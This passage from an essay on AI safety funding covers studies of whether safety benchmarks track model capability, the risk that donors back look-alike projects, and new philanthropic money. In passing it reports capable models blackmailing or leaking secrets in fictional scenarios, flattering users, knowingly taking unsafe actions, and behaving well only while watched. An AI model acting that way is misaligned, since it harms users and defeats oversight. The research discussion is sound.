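They first gave each model a capabilities score. They collected results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and rescaled each test to an average of zero and a variance of one. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its result on that combination. Among the 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in results. Scores ran from −7.56 for a very small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

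Next they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, arranging the results so that a higher number always meant safer. For each benchmark they calculated a Spearman correlation between the models' capability and safety rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

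| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | answers language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
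| AdvGLUE | copes with typos and other deliberate changes to a text | 65.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| IFEval | follows instructions that are easy to check | 57.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RuLES Red Team | keeps to rules when a user tries to get round them | 16.1% |
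| GCG | resists jailbreaks found by automated search | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP | resists jailbreaks written by another AI | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

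Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capabilities. The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The computing power used in training predicted many of the results about as well as the capabilities score did, so a developer could often improve its "safety" results just by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table. They flattered users more and knew more that would help someone build a weapon.

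A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to its correlation with general capabilities. ETHICS and Sycophancy both concern morality, but the first tests whether a model knows what is right and the second tests how it behaves. The BBQ bias test has a correlation of 76.8 per cent when the context settles the correct answer and −37.3 per cent when the context is ambiguous. BBQ includes the unambiguous version only for comparison, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result.

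Even the choice of formula can matter. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Many researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. The score is the sum of calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model answers every yes-or-no question with 90 per cent confidence and another with 60 per cent, and each is right exactly that often. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the second looks much worse.

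In the data, better Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test. A measure that leaves out the second term had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing two calibration techniques on one model, where accuracy may stay the same, but object to using it to compare different models.

### Tests on newer models

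These findings cover models from 2024, and not the strongest ones. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of their main analysis, and in a separate comparison OpenAI's GPT-4o scored well above every model they had included. Eight of the 26 chat models also belonged to one family, Qwen-1.5, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a related study of up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It compared their results on four safety benchmarks for AI agents with their capability, measured by GPQA and one other test. The more capable models completed more ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 (60 per cent on the scale above). But they were also more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, where the correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44. When the researchers added newer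 models, for a total of 40, this correlation weakened to −0.16, though the change may have been due to chance.

Their results also depended on the scoring. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. When the researchers gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. When they counted only the safe records that a model correctly recognised, the correlation fell to 0.16. The benchmark's official score was easy to game, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

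Wang and colleagues are independent researchers who ran each model once per benchmark and describe their analyses as exploratory. They acknowledge that small samples can mislead. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they tested 18. They also found that equally capable models from different companies could have quite different safety scores. This suggests that developers' choices matter as well as capability, although the study could not establish the cause.

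*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 agent benchmarks, also found preliminary evidence in several of them that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. In some tests, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and did it anyway, which is consistent with the difference between ETHICS and Sycophancy.

### Why a high correlation does not make work useless

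A high correlation between a safety score and capability is mainly evidence about *q*. Companies will keep making models more capable for their own reasons, so a score that rises with capability will probably rise without a donor's help. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

It is much weaker evidence about *R*, because the correlation compares models, and a funder usually wants to know about a method. A new technique might make a model far more honest without making it any more capable. Testing the same model on an honesty benchmark before and after applying the technique could detect this, even if scores on the benchmark generally rise with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons can work but do not trust researchers to stick to them. In early research on how models handle corrupted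 images, some measures controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

The correlation may also have causes other than capability. A company rich enough to train a very capable model can probably afford more safety training too, in which case some of the apparent effect of capability comes from that training. A low correlation also proves little, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test that gave random scores would have no correlation with capabilities, and a good test for racial bias may have a low correlation but no bearing on extinction. Some kinds of safety work had no well-established benchmarks to analyse, including anomaly detection, which is close to what the monitoring company sells.

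The monitoring company could still learn from this research how to make its case to a donor. If it reports that agents cheat less after customers switch to a newer model, it has shown nothing about its own product. It would do better to show that the same agent cheats less with the tool than without it, and that the difference does not shrink when the company repeats the test with a more capable agent. The donor would then have some reason to think that *R* is above zero, and could ask why the customers are not paying for the work themselves.

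## Why new funders may back the wrong projects

Many new donors do not know enough about AI safety to put those questions to the monitoring company. A software executive might read a book about extinction, decide to give $5 million to AI safety, and only then start looking for something to fund. Her $5 million is free-floating funding, because she committed it before she could judge where it should go. A minister's goodwill is also free-floating if he wants voters to see him supporting AI safety but does not know what the field needs.

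The executive does not have to spend the money at once. She could study the field, hire an adviser or give the money to an informed funder, and then it would no longer be free-floating. The worry is that she might fund the wrong projects before she does any of these.

### Why resemblance sells

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper, "The Market for 'Lemons'", showed how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Its main example was used cars, including "lemons" (American slang for bad ones). Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Half the cars are good, but only the owners know which. Buyers will therefore offer at most the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse, so only lemons stay on the market. Buyers eventually realise this and offer no more than $4,000. No good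 cars are sold, even though any price between $8,000 and $10,000 would benefit both buyer and seller.

Something similar can happen with grants. Suppose a serious attempt to detect hidden misalignment costs $1 million, and a look-alike costs $400,000 and impresses a new funder just as much. The look-alike seems to her like the same work at less than half the price, so she funds it. The serious team can respond by doing less research and more presentation, or its members can take jobs in industry. Either way, she gets less of the research she wanted.

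The comparison is imperfect, mostly in ways that make the problem worse for donors. Akerlof's buyers know they can't tell good cars from bad and lower their offers to match, whereas a newcomer to AI safety may not suspect that look-alikes exist and will pay full price. A car buyer also finds out within months whether the car is bad, and can warn others. Akerlof pointed out that sellers use guarantees and brand names to reassure buyers, but no founder can compensate donors if humanity goes extinct. Asking founders to risk their own savings would not screen out those who sincerely believe in their look-alikes, because they would willingly do it.

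### What a newcomer can check

Funders have good reason to find revenue persuasive, because it is hard to fake. If 200 companies pay for a tool that monitors coding agents, the tool probably does something they want. A demonstration is persuasive because a donor can watch the tool catch a cheating agent that same afternoon. A famous customer, such as a large bank, is persuasive because it will have examined the product more thoroughly than she can. But the bank was checking whether the tool would save it money or embarrassment, and had no reason to check whether the tool made extinction less likely.

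A research group with a theory of how AI might escape human control has much less to show a new funder than a commercial project does. The funder would have to follow a long argument about systems that do not exist yet, and would then find that specialists disagree about it.

This is plausible psychology, but nobody seems to have measured how strongly newcomers prefer look-alikes, and the preference might be weak. A philanthropist may decide that a company with 200 paying customers doesn't need a gift. Someone moved by the fear of extinction may be bored by compliance software and excited by the strange theory. Rich people also tend to ask other donors for advice before giving away large sums. The preference is probably strongest among funders who count revenue in a project's favour, as investors do.

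### How $100 million might divide

An invented example helps to show how much harm the preference could do. Suppose there are 100 projects, of which 20 are useful and 80 are look-alikes, and each look-alike is three times as attractive to newcomers as each useful project. If newcomers divide their money in proportion to attractiveness, the share that reaches useful work is

share = *U* / (*U* + *kL*)

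where *U* is the number of useful projects, *L* the number of look-alikes and *k* how many times more attractive a look-alike is. Here the share is 20 / (20 + 3 × 80) = 20/260, or about 7.7 per cent. Of $100 million in new money, about $7.7 million reaches useful work and $92.3 million goes to look-alikes.

Useful projects can still gain from this. Suppose informed funders were already giving them $10 million. Their total rises to $17.7 million, so they can do more than before, even though useful work now gets only 16 per cent of the money that people call AI safety funding. The fall in that percentage is dilution, which does not by itself reduce anyone's funding. Useful work ends up with less money only if the newcomers' arrival displaces more than $7.7 million, or 77 per cent, of what informed funders were giving.

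| How much more attractive a look-alike is | New money reaching useful work | Informed money that must disappear before useful work loses |
|---|---|---|
| Equally attractive | $20 million | more than all of it |
| 3 times | $7.7 million | 77% |
| 10 times | $2.4 million | 24% |
| 30 times | $0.8 million | 8% |

The threshold looks high because the example has ten times as much new money as informed money. In 2026 the proportions are closer to the reverse. Manifund's bulletin forecasts about $1.6 billion this year from funders other than the OpenAI Foundation, and $250 million from the foundation. Suppose, for illustration, that all of the $1.6 billion goes to useful work and that the foundation chooses as badly as the newcomers in the example. Useful work would gain about $19 million from the foundation, and a loss of only 1.2 per cent of the other money would cancel that gain. When newcomers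 bring little money compared with existing funders, they add little benefit to offset any disruption they cause.

Look-alikes can disrupt research even if no funder withdraws a grant. Most of a research group's budget goes on salaries. If look-alikes compete for the same engineers and push salaries up by 2 per cent, $1.6 billion pays for about $31 million less work, which is also more than the gain.

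The example also assumes that the newcomers' $100 million would not otherwise have gone to AI safety. That may be true of venture capital, which is largely a separate pool. It is less likely for the software executive, who had already set her money aside for the cause. If newcomers like her had waited and hired an adviser who sent just 10 per cent of the money to useful projects, those projects would have received $10 million instead of $7.7 million. So an estimate of displacement has to include the better gifts that newcomers would have made later.

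### Kuhn's warning about grift

Ben Kuhn, a technology executive, argued in 2022 that dilution eventually becomes harmful. He wrote on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has supplied many of AI safety's donors and researchers. The movement had recently become much richer, and other members worried that spending freely would look bad or cloud people's judgement. Kuhn thought the biggest danger was grift, meaning that easy money would attract people who did not share the movement's aims at all.

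He argued that losing half the money to grift would do more than halve the movement's effectiveness, because the proportion would not stay at half. Grifters have an incentive to gain power and to make it harder for anyone to find out what works, and honest people dislike working among them and leave. He expected that without countermeasures, grift would take over almost completely.

In terms of the worked example, the newcomers' money changes the number of useful projects as well as adding to their funds. If the bad atmosphere drives away 10 of the 20 useful teams, the loss could easily exceed $7.7 million. But Kuhn's mechanism depends on bad faith. A sincere founder with a misguided product doesn't want to stop others from finding out the truth, and may be pleasant to work with, so look-alikes could multiply without causing the departures Kuhn feared.

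Six months after Kuhn's post, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. He had been one of the movement's main sources of new money, so the worst deception came from a donor rather than from grant applicants.

### The money now arriving

The next wave could be far larger. Anthropic has sold shares to the public for the first time, and trading began on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its staff and its founders plan to give away Anthropic shares.

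| Source | Size | Status in late November 2026 | Committed to AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion in shares | Fund holds the shares; no timetable for giving | No |
| Anthropic staff, with company match | about $70 billion in shares | Pledged; most staff cannot give until spring 2027 | Partly, at each donor's choice |
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion in shares at the sale price | Revocable pledge; sales restricted for up to a year | Undecided |
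| OpenAI Foundation | stake of about $130 billion in March; at least $1 billion planned for 2026 | Giving has begun | Partly |
| The Alignment Project (British government and partners) | more than £27 million | Funding committed by February | Yes |

The figures for Anthropic's fund and staff use the 23 November share price of $87.64, almost 10 per cent below the first day's closing price. The staff figure is the least certain of the confirmed pledges because it relies on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch of how much employees have promised. Added to that estimate is the company's match, which is three shares for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each one from newer staff.

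Little of this money is uncommitted funding for AI safety in the strict sense. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it will keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company because that research has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. For the fund, it suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, and it gives the effects of AI on jobs as an example of a problem to address. So the largest block of money that has moved has no stated connection with existential risk. The remark about for-profit value is notable from a company that wants to prevent catastrophe, because it implies that customers already pay for some of this research. That is a reason for donors to be careful about funding more of the same kind.

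The staff's giving is more closely connected to AI safety. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch interviews with employees and institutions suggesting that the money will probably go to groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety research. But KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes charities for extreme poverty and wild animals preparing for the same donors. If staff gave away 5 per cent of the $70 billion each year, and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $700 million a year. Those percentages are guesses, and real giving could be much slower, because many donors will use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

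Unlike most new donors, these donors train AI models for a living, so they can judge a technical proposal better than most philanthropists can. They may be worse at judging policy work, and many will share their employer's view of the risk.

The founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their holdings is the largest pledge and the least firm. Anthropic calls it a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent in the share prospectus. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* counts this pledge in its estimate that roughly 20 per cent of the company is dedicated to public purposes.

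The OpenAI Foundation is further along. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) contrasts the planned $1 billion with the $7.6 million the foundation gave away in 2024, of which $1 million went to an AI safety fund that has since disbanded. But much of the new money is for medical research, jobs and community groups. In October the foundation announced $50 million for 163 local charities. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes them as exploring how AI can help with community services, the arts and local journalism. Nobody has presented these grants as protection against extinction, so they are not look-alikes, but a careless count of "AI philanthropy" would include them.

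Government funding is tiny by comparison. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute, typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI's contribution pays for more of the projects the institute has already vetted and gives the company no say in choosing them. Funding projects that an expert has already chosen is one way for new donors who cannot judge projects themselves to avoid the lemons problem.

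La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) estimated in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk had together promised nearly $300 billion to philanthropy, and noted that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic had published no detailed plans for their funds. Even one per cent of that money would be enough to transform AI safety, and nobody knows yet whether the people choosing the grants will be well informed.

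### How grantmakers choose

Paying for expert choices helps only if there are enough experts. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. The $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026 comes to between $31 million and $62 million per evaluator.

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and had made over $140 million in grants that year, up from $40 million in 2024. The organisation judged that the benefit per dollar stayed about the same as the team grew, though the people making this assessment had also chosen the grants. If they were right, the team had previously been missing good projects for lack of time, and did not yet have to fund weak ones.

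Critics on the field's forums claim that grantmakers rely on superficial markers. They complain that money follows personal networks in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the biggest funders prefer applicants who will never say anything embarrassing. They offer impressions more than data, and some label their own remarks as speculation. Still, a grant investigator responsible for tens of millions of dollars a year has to take shortcuts. A colleague's recommendation is an obvious one, and it can be informative if the colleague knows the work.

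A preference for projects that are easy to explain is more worrying. Longview Philanthropy runs a fund that looks for projects whose theory of impact will appeal to a wide range of donors. That is sensible for a fund that raises money from them, but being easy to explain is one of look-alikes' main advantages. An informed funder that has to satisfy uninformed donors may end up choosing projects partly as those donors would. Prizes and other payments for results might require fewer experts to choose recipients, but someone would still have to decide which results matter.

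The OpenAI Foundation is trying to hire its own expertise. Its job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, seeks a "founding grantmaker" for a programme covering independent tests of AI models, industry standards, and research on how to interpret, align and control models. Much of this overlaps with what informed funders already support. But the stated aim, that more capable systems "can be trusted with increasingly consequential tasks", is broad enough to include both a tool that prevents a catastrophe and one that persuades a bank to automate its loans department.

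The wider programme has the same ambiguity. The OpenAI Foundation describes its work on "AI resilience" as practical technical solutions for maximising AI's benefits and minimising its risks. *Resilience in the age of AI* compares this work to the building codes and fire departments that made fire safer, and the independent testing bodies that did the same for electricity. The analogy suits AI failures that people survive, because cities could learn from each fire and rebuild. It offers much less comfort to someone who expects a sudden and irreversible catastrophe. A grantmaker could follow the Foundation's description faithfully and fund either mostly existential safety or mostly product quality.

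### Whether useful work is losing out

There is little sign so far that new donors have displaced informed funders, but few new donors had arrived by July 2026. The established funders in Manifund's table expect to give nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to "spend faster" in response to the new AI wealth. He was talking about all of its causes, but a displaced funder would give less in response to new money, not more. Displacement is still possible, since these funders might have grown even faster otherwise.

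Displacement of staff is more likely, because experienced people are scarcer than money. The OpenAI Foundation recruited its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, from Coefficient Giving, and its search for a safety grantmaker will draw on Hazell's 30 to 60 people. One informed person moving between funders need not be a loss, and it may be a considerable gain if she brings good judgement to a much larger budget. The damage would come from people leaving useful research for a look-alike that pays better. Many people could describe such a move, but nobody seems to have counted how many have happened. A count would be feasible because researchers' old and new employers are usually public, though someone would have to classify the employers.

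The collapse of FTX shows another way a rush of money can displace people. Its charitable fund had promised a large increase in AI safety funding, and some people left paid jobs to start projects because they expected that money. When it vanished, more projects were competing for roughly the old amount. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that hundreds of people may have made career decisions they would later regret. Anthropic is a very different company from FTX, but pledges made in shares can lose value quickly, and a group that hires in anticipation of them takes a similar risk.

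Attention is the hardest of the three to measure. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyberdefence, starting with the operators of essential services in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the help as AI tools, training and technical aid. This help may well prevent serious attacks, and Campos and Schiff list attacks on infrastructure among the extreme risks. But it does nothing to stop a system from escaping its developer's control, and a reader of that headline might conclude that OpenAI has answered its critics. Researchers could test this by showing the announcement to half of a group of voters and asking the whole group whether they want stricter rules for AI companies. Without such tests, the claim that commercial safety projects reassure the public is still a guess.

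### Funders with a stake in AI companies

Well-informed funders can still have conflicts of interest. Several of the field's largest donors have owned shares in the companies whose products worry them, so they could profit from work that makes AI easier to sell. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and Anthropic wholly owns its own fund.

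A funder's stake in an AI company can change in value by more than the funder gives away. If the OpenAI Foundation's holding is worth $130 billion, a 1 per cent rise in OpenAI's value makes the foundation $1.3 billion richer, which is more than the minimum it planned to give away this year. A grant that helped customers to trust chatbots could, in principle, pay for itself by raising OpenAI's value, while funding a successful campaign to halt the training of more powerful models would threaten the foundation's wealth.

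Some forum users therefore expect the new Anthropic money to go to technical research done in or alongside AI companies, leaving little for people who want to stop those companies. They fear such research will reassure the public while the race continues. People who think alignment is solvable will see these grants as what the field needs.

Funders have taken some precautions. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson. This removes the personal gain, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's success. The transfer also doesn't address friendships between funders and company staff, which some critics consider a bigger problem than money.

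The incentives are mixed. A shareholder would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and companies sometimes support rules that restrict them. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A funder's refusal to pay for campaigning also doesn't prove a conflict of interest. American law severely limits what private foundations can spend on lobbying, and funders may doubt that a campaign would work. An outsider who sees only the list of grants cannot tell why a funder refused.

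## Why early funding mistakes could last

Step 4 of the argument is that early money has lasting effects in a young field. A field is young here if it has no agreed measure of progress, few people able to judge its work, and more newcomers than veterans. Nobody can prove that a project failed without an agreed measure, and most projects get little scrutiny because so few people can judge them. Newcomers learn mainly from one another because they outnumber the veterans. Age in years matters less, since an old field can become young again if enough money and people arrive at once.

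### Whether AI safety is still a young field

AI safety still has no agreed measure of progress. About half of its benchmarks largely track capabilities, and specialists disagree about what should replace them. One critic of the field recounts asking a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic how to tell whether the company was making progress. The researcher said the best way was to use Claude, the company's chatbot, and see how aligned it was. That is a sensible way to judge a product, but it would miss a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

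People qualified to judge grants have also been scarce for years. In July 2023 a commenter on John Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that Open Philanthropy's staff felt they had too few qualified grantmakers to distribute money fast enough. In May 2026 the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still said it had too few. A commenter replying to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggested that the shortage was partly a choice, because organisations that appeal for staff often reject many capable applicants. The same commenter claimed to know of five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million immediately.

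Newcomers to AI safety probably outnumber veterans. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. This overstates the field's growth, because most applicants don't get in. But if a field more than doubles in three years and nobody leaves, most of its people have less than three years' experience, and AI safety's funding has grown much faster than that.

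The field still fits the description. However, Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, describes a close network of funders and researchers who hire one another and often live together. Such a network can keep out weak newcomers, but it can also keep a mistake from being corrected if all the funders share it.

### Wentworth's argument

In his post, the alignment researcher Wentworth wrote that good projects had begun to outnumber the available grants. A reader asked why so few people were requesting government money. Wentworth replied that he would prefer no funding to public funding. Someone then asked what would go wrong if alignment received $100 billion a year.

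He first claims that a field's typical researchers, not its best ones, decide which work spreads. He wrote that the best psychologists knew enough statistics to recognise a worthless study but the typical psychologist did not, so psychology filled with popular findings that failed when other people repeated the experiments. He returned to this claim in a separate post, *The Median Researcher Problem*.

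Wentworth expected $100 billion in funding to attract many people whose projects would be called alignment research but do nothing to solve alignment. They would soon make up over 90 per cent of the field. The work they admired would spread, and it would receive grants because politicians who cannot judge research defer to whomever the field treats as an expert. Established researchers would defend the new standards, since better ones would expose the weaknesses in their own work. Anyone doing something useful would have to work around the funding system.

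In medicine, clinical trials limit this process. A drug company may win over every expert in the field, but its drug still has to work in patients. Alignment has no such test, so Wentworth thought it would suffer more than other sciences from the same flood.

Wentworth used cancer research to illustrate both wasted research and how a field corrects it. He pointed to a chart showing that cancer treatments pass clinical trials less often than treatments in other areas of medicine. He found it plausible that a tenfold cut in cancer funding would raise the pass rate to the normal level and leave the benefits roughly unchanged. This is a bold reading, because if 1,000 trials produce 50 successes, 100 trials can produce 50 only if half of them succeed, so the normal pass rate would have to be ten times the rate for cancer. Cancer may also just be harder to treat. Wentworth acknowledged that the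 chart doesn't show most cancer research to be useless, and that the field has made steady progress because trials reveal what works.

When a commenter challenged him to name any research that public funding would prevent, Wentworth called it the wrong question and told a parable. A farmer catches a leprechaun, who points out the tree that hides his gold in exchange for his freedom. The farmer marks the tree with a ribbon, makes the leprechaun promise not to touch it, and goes home for a shovel. When he returns, every tree in the forest has a ribbon, so he can't tell where to dig even though the gold is still there.

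Useful research might also continue after a large increase in funding but do no good because nobody can identify it. Wentworth did not mind a little worthless work. He thought it became harmful once competent researchers had trouble finding one another, newcomers mostly learned to do worthless research, or outsiders could no longer trust an expert chosen at random. Suppose a minister consults three experts at random and follows the majority. The majority will be sound about 65 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of experts have sound judgement, but only about 3 per cent of the time if 10 per cent do.

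A simple model shows why the lack of a test matters so much. Suppose a field has nine useful projects for every look-alike, but look-alikes are *k* times as attractive to funders, and the number of projects of each kind grows in proportion to the money it receives. Some test removes a share *c* of the look-alikes in each funding round. Then

useful projects per look-alike after *n* rounds = 9 / (*k*(1 − *c*))^*n*

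If *k* is 1.5 and there is no test, useful projects fall from 90 per cent of the field to 54 per cent after five rounds and 14 per cent after ten. If a test removes a third of the look-alikes each round, it cancels their advantage and the useful share stays at 90 per cent. If funders lose their preference for look-alikes after ten rounds without a test, *k* falls to 1, but the useful share stays at 14 per cent as long as there is still no test. To restore it, funders would have to favour useful projects, which requires being able to recognise them.

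The model keeps *k* constant, but Wentworth would expect it to rise as standards fall. But his conclusion was more cautious than his examples suggest. Leaving aside capabilities research, he was unsure whether blind government funding would do good or harm, and was confident only that it would achieve less than a tenth of what its size implied. He expected overall harm mainly because the money would also speed up that research.

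### From government money to commercial money

Wentworth thought the key question was how well funders understood the field, and he preferred the private funders of 2023 because they had taken alignment seriously before it was fashionable. He was not writing about businesses, but a newcomer with uncommitted money is in much the same position as the politicians he discussed. His argument therefore applies fairly directly when that newcomer funds a company whose "AI safety" work does not reduce existential risk.

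Commercial customers, such as a bank buying a monitoring tool, do not choose products by which researchers the field admires. Commercial projects that only resemble safety research can therefore multiply without changing the field's standards, especially if they publish nothing. The lasting harm would have to come through jobs. If these companies employ most of the people with "AI safety" on their CVs, a minister looking for an expert will probably find one of their employees.

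Sales also partly test a company's products, since customers stop paying for tools that don't work. A field full of businesses might contain less worthless work than Wentworth's flooded field, but it would move steadily towards what customers want. That shift could be harder to reverse, because companies with enough revenue can carry on without funders.

### The replies to Wentworth

Several commenters thought Wentworth was far too pessimistic. One doubted that 300 perfectly coordinated people could do more against cancer than the existing, wasteful system. Another said that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, a fairly small field, so it was far below the size at which extra money stops helping.

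Machine learning seems to be a counterexample, since it grew huge, largely with public money as far as the commenter knew, and still made good progress. The commenter suggested this was because experiments give quick results and top conferences reject about three-quarters of papers. Wentworth thinks alignment lacks quick results. Conferences could help alignment too, but they have become a weaker filter. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to review papers, and that many safety researchers publish online instead because even a three-month wait seems too long.

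Another commenter attributed France's strength in pure mathematics to its many secure public posts. French mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields medals, the subject's best-known prize, compared with 15 for the United States. A mathematician in France may get a permanent post at about 30, roughly a decade earlier than in Britain or America, and can then spend years on one hard problem.

The Fields medals are weak evidence. Dorozynski's *French Lament Decline of Mathematics*, written when France had won five of the 30 medals awarded since 1950, noted that only one of the five had come in the previous 20 years. Huneman's *A Threat to the Quality of Academic Research in France* credits almost half of all Fields medals to members of the CNRS, a public body with 11,500 permanent researchers. That is far more than France's 13 of 66, so Huneman may be counting foreign winners who have worked there.

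Mathematicians can also check a proof line by line, but as one commenter objected, an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. The French example is more useful as advice about how to fund people. A researcher with a permanent post does not have to please the next funder or customer, so bad standards affect her work less. However, the same post would protect a researcher whose work is worthless.

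In the reply most relevant to commercial projects, the commenter granted that theoretical alignment research might suffer as Wentworth described, but expected empirical work, such as interpretability and experiments on AI agents, to hold up better because researchers find out whether their methods work. Wentworth answered that feedback is worst where the danger is greatest. He argued that people will deal with the failures they can foresee without much research, while the failures that might kill everyone are the ones nobody foresees, so nobody can test for them. He agreed that interpretability could provide a foundation for later work, but feared that the whole field would concentrate on questions with quick answers and ignore the dangerous ones.

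Wentworth's distinction between visible and hidden failures is probably too sharp. Developers knew about jailbreaks for years without eliminating them, so seeing a failure does not guarantee a fix. Researchers can also create some hidden failures on purpose, such as by training a model to conceal a goal and asking colleagues to find it. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so finding it is only limited evidence that researchers could find an accidental one. Anyone who trusts such experiments will think the field is less vulnerable to bad funding than Wentworth does.

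### Evidence that mistakes persist

Psychology kept its bad research practices for about half a century after a warning about them. A comment on *The Median Researcher Problem* quotes the warning, from the late 1950s, that psychologists were not publishing negative results, which would let false findings build up. Practices changed little until a wave of failed replications in the early 2010s. Psychologists could have repeated one another's experiments at any time, but alignment researchers have no such test for the failures they fear most.

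Ignorance of statistics may not have been the main cause. Another commenter remembered a researcher who admitted, before the replication crisis, that the field's foundations were shaky but carried on because everyone had to do the same. Others thought lab heads, or a small and influential minority, mattered more than typical researchers. One compared psychology with planetary science, where evidence is also scarce but standards are sound because the public isn't impatient for answers. On this view, commercial projects endanger AI safety by increasing the rewards for quick answers. Braun, in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that jobs and funding already discourage typical safety researchers from attempting ambitious problems.

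Some evidence suggests that leaders matter more in AI safety as well. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal calculations, attracted a rush of researchers. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who called the rush misguided and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in the area. If Hendrycks is right, a few powerful people can push the field in the wrong direction or start to correct it.

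Open Philanthropy's early grants seem to have had a longer-lasting effect. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose mathematical research had little support among mainstream AI researchers. Critics say these choices reduced the institute to a niche in the field it had founded and helped redefine alignment as work on the kinds of AI that companies were already building. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers then did so much to advance AI that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

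This history supports the claim that early funding has lasting effects, but an informed funder made the grants, so it is weak evidence about newcomers. It also doesn't show that the grants were a mistake. The success of language models might have moved the field in the same direction anyway, and some researchers believe later events showed that people were right to bet on studying them.

### What outsiders think "AI safety" means

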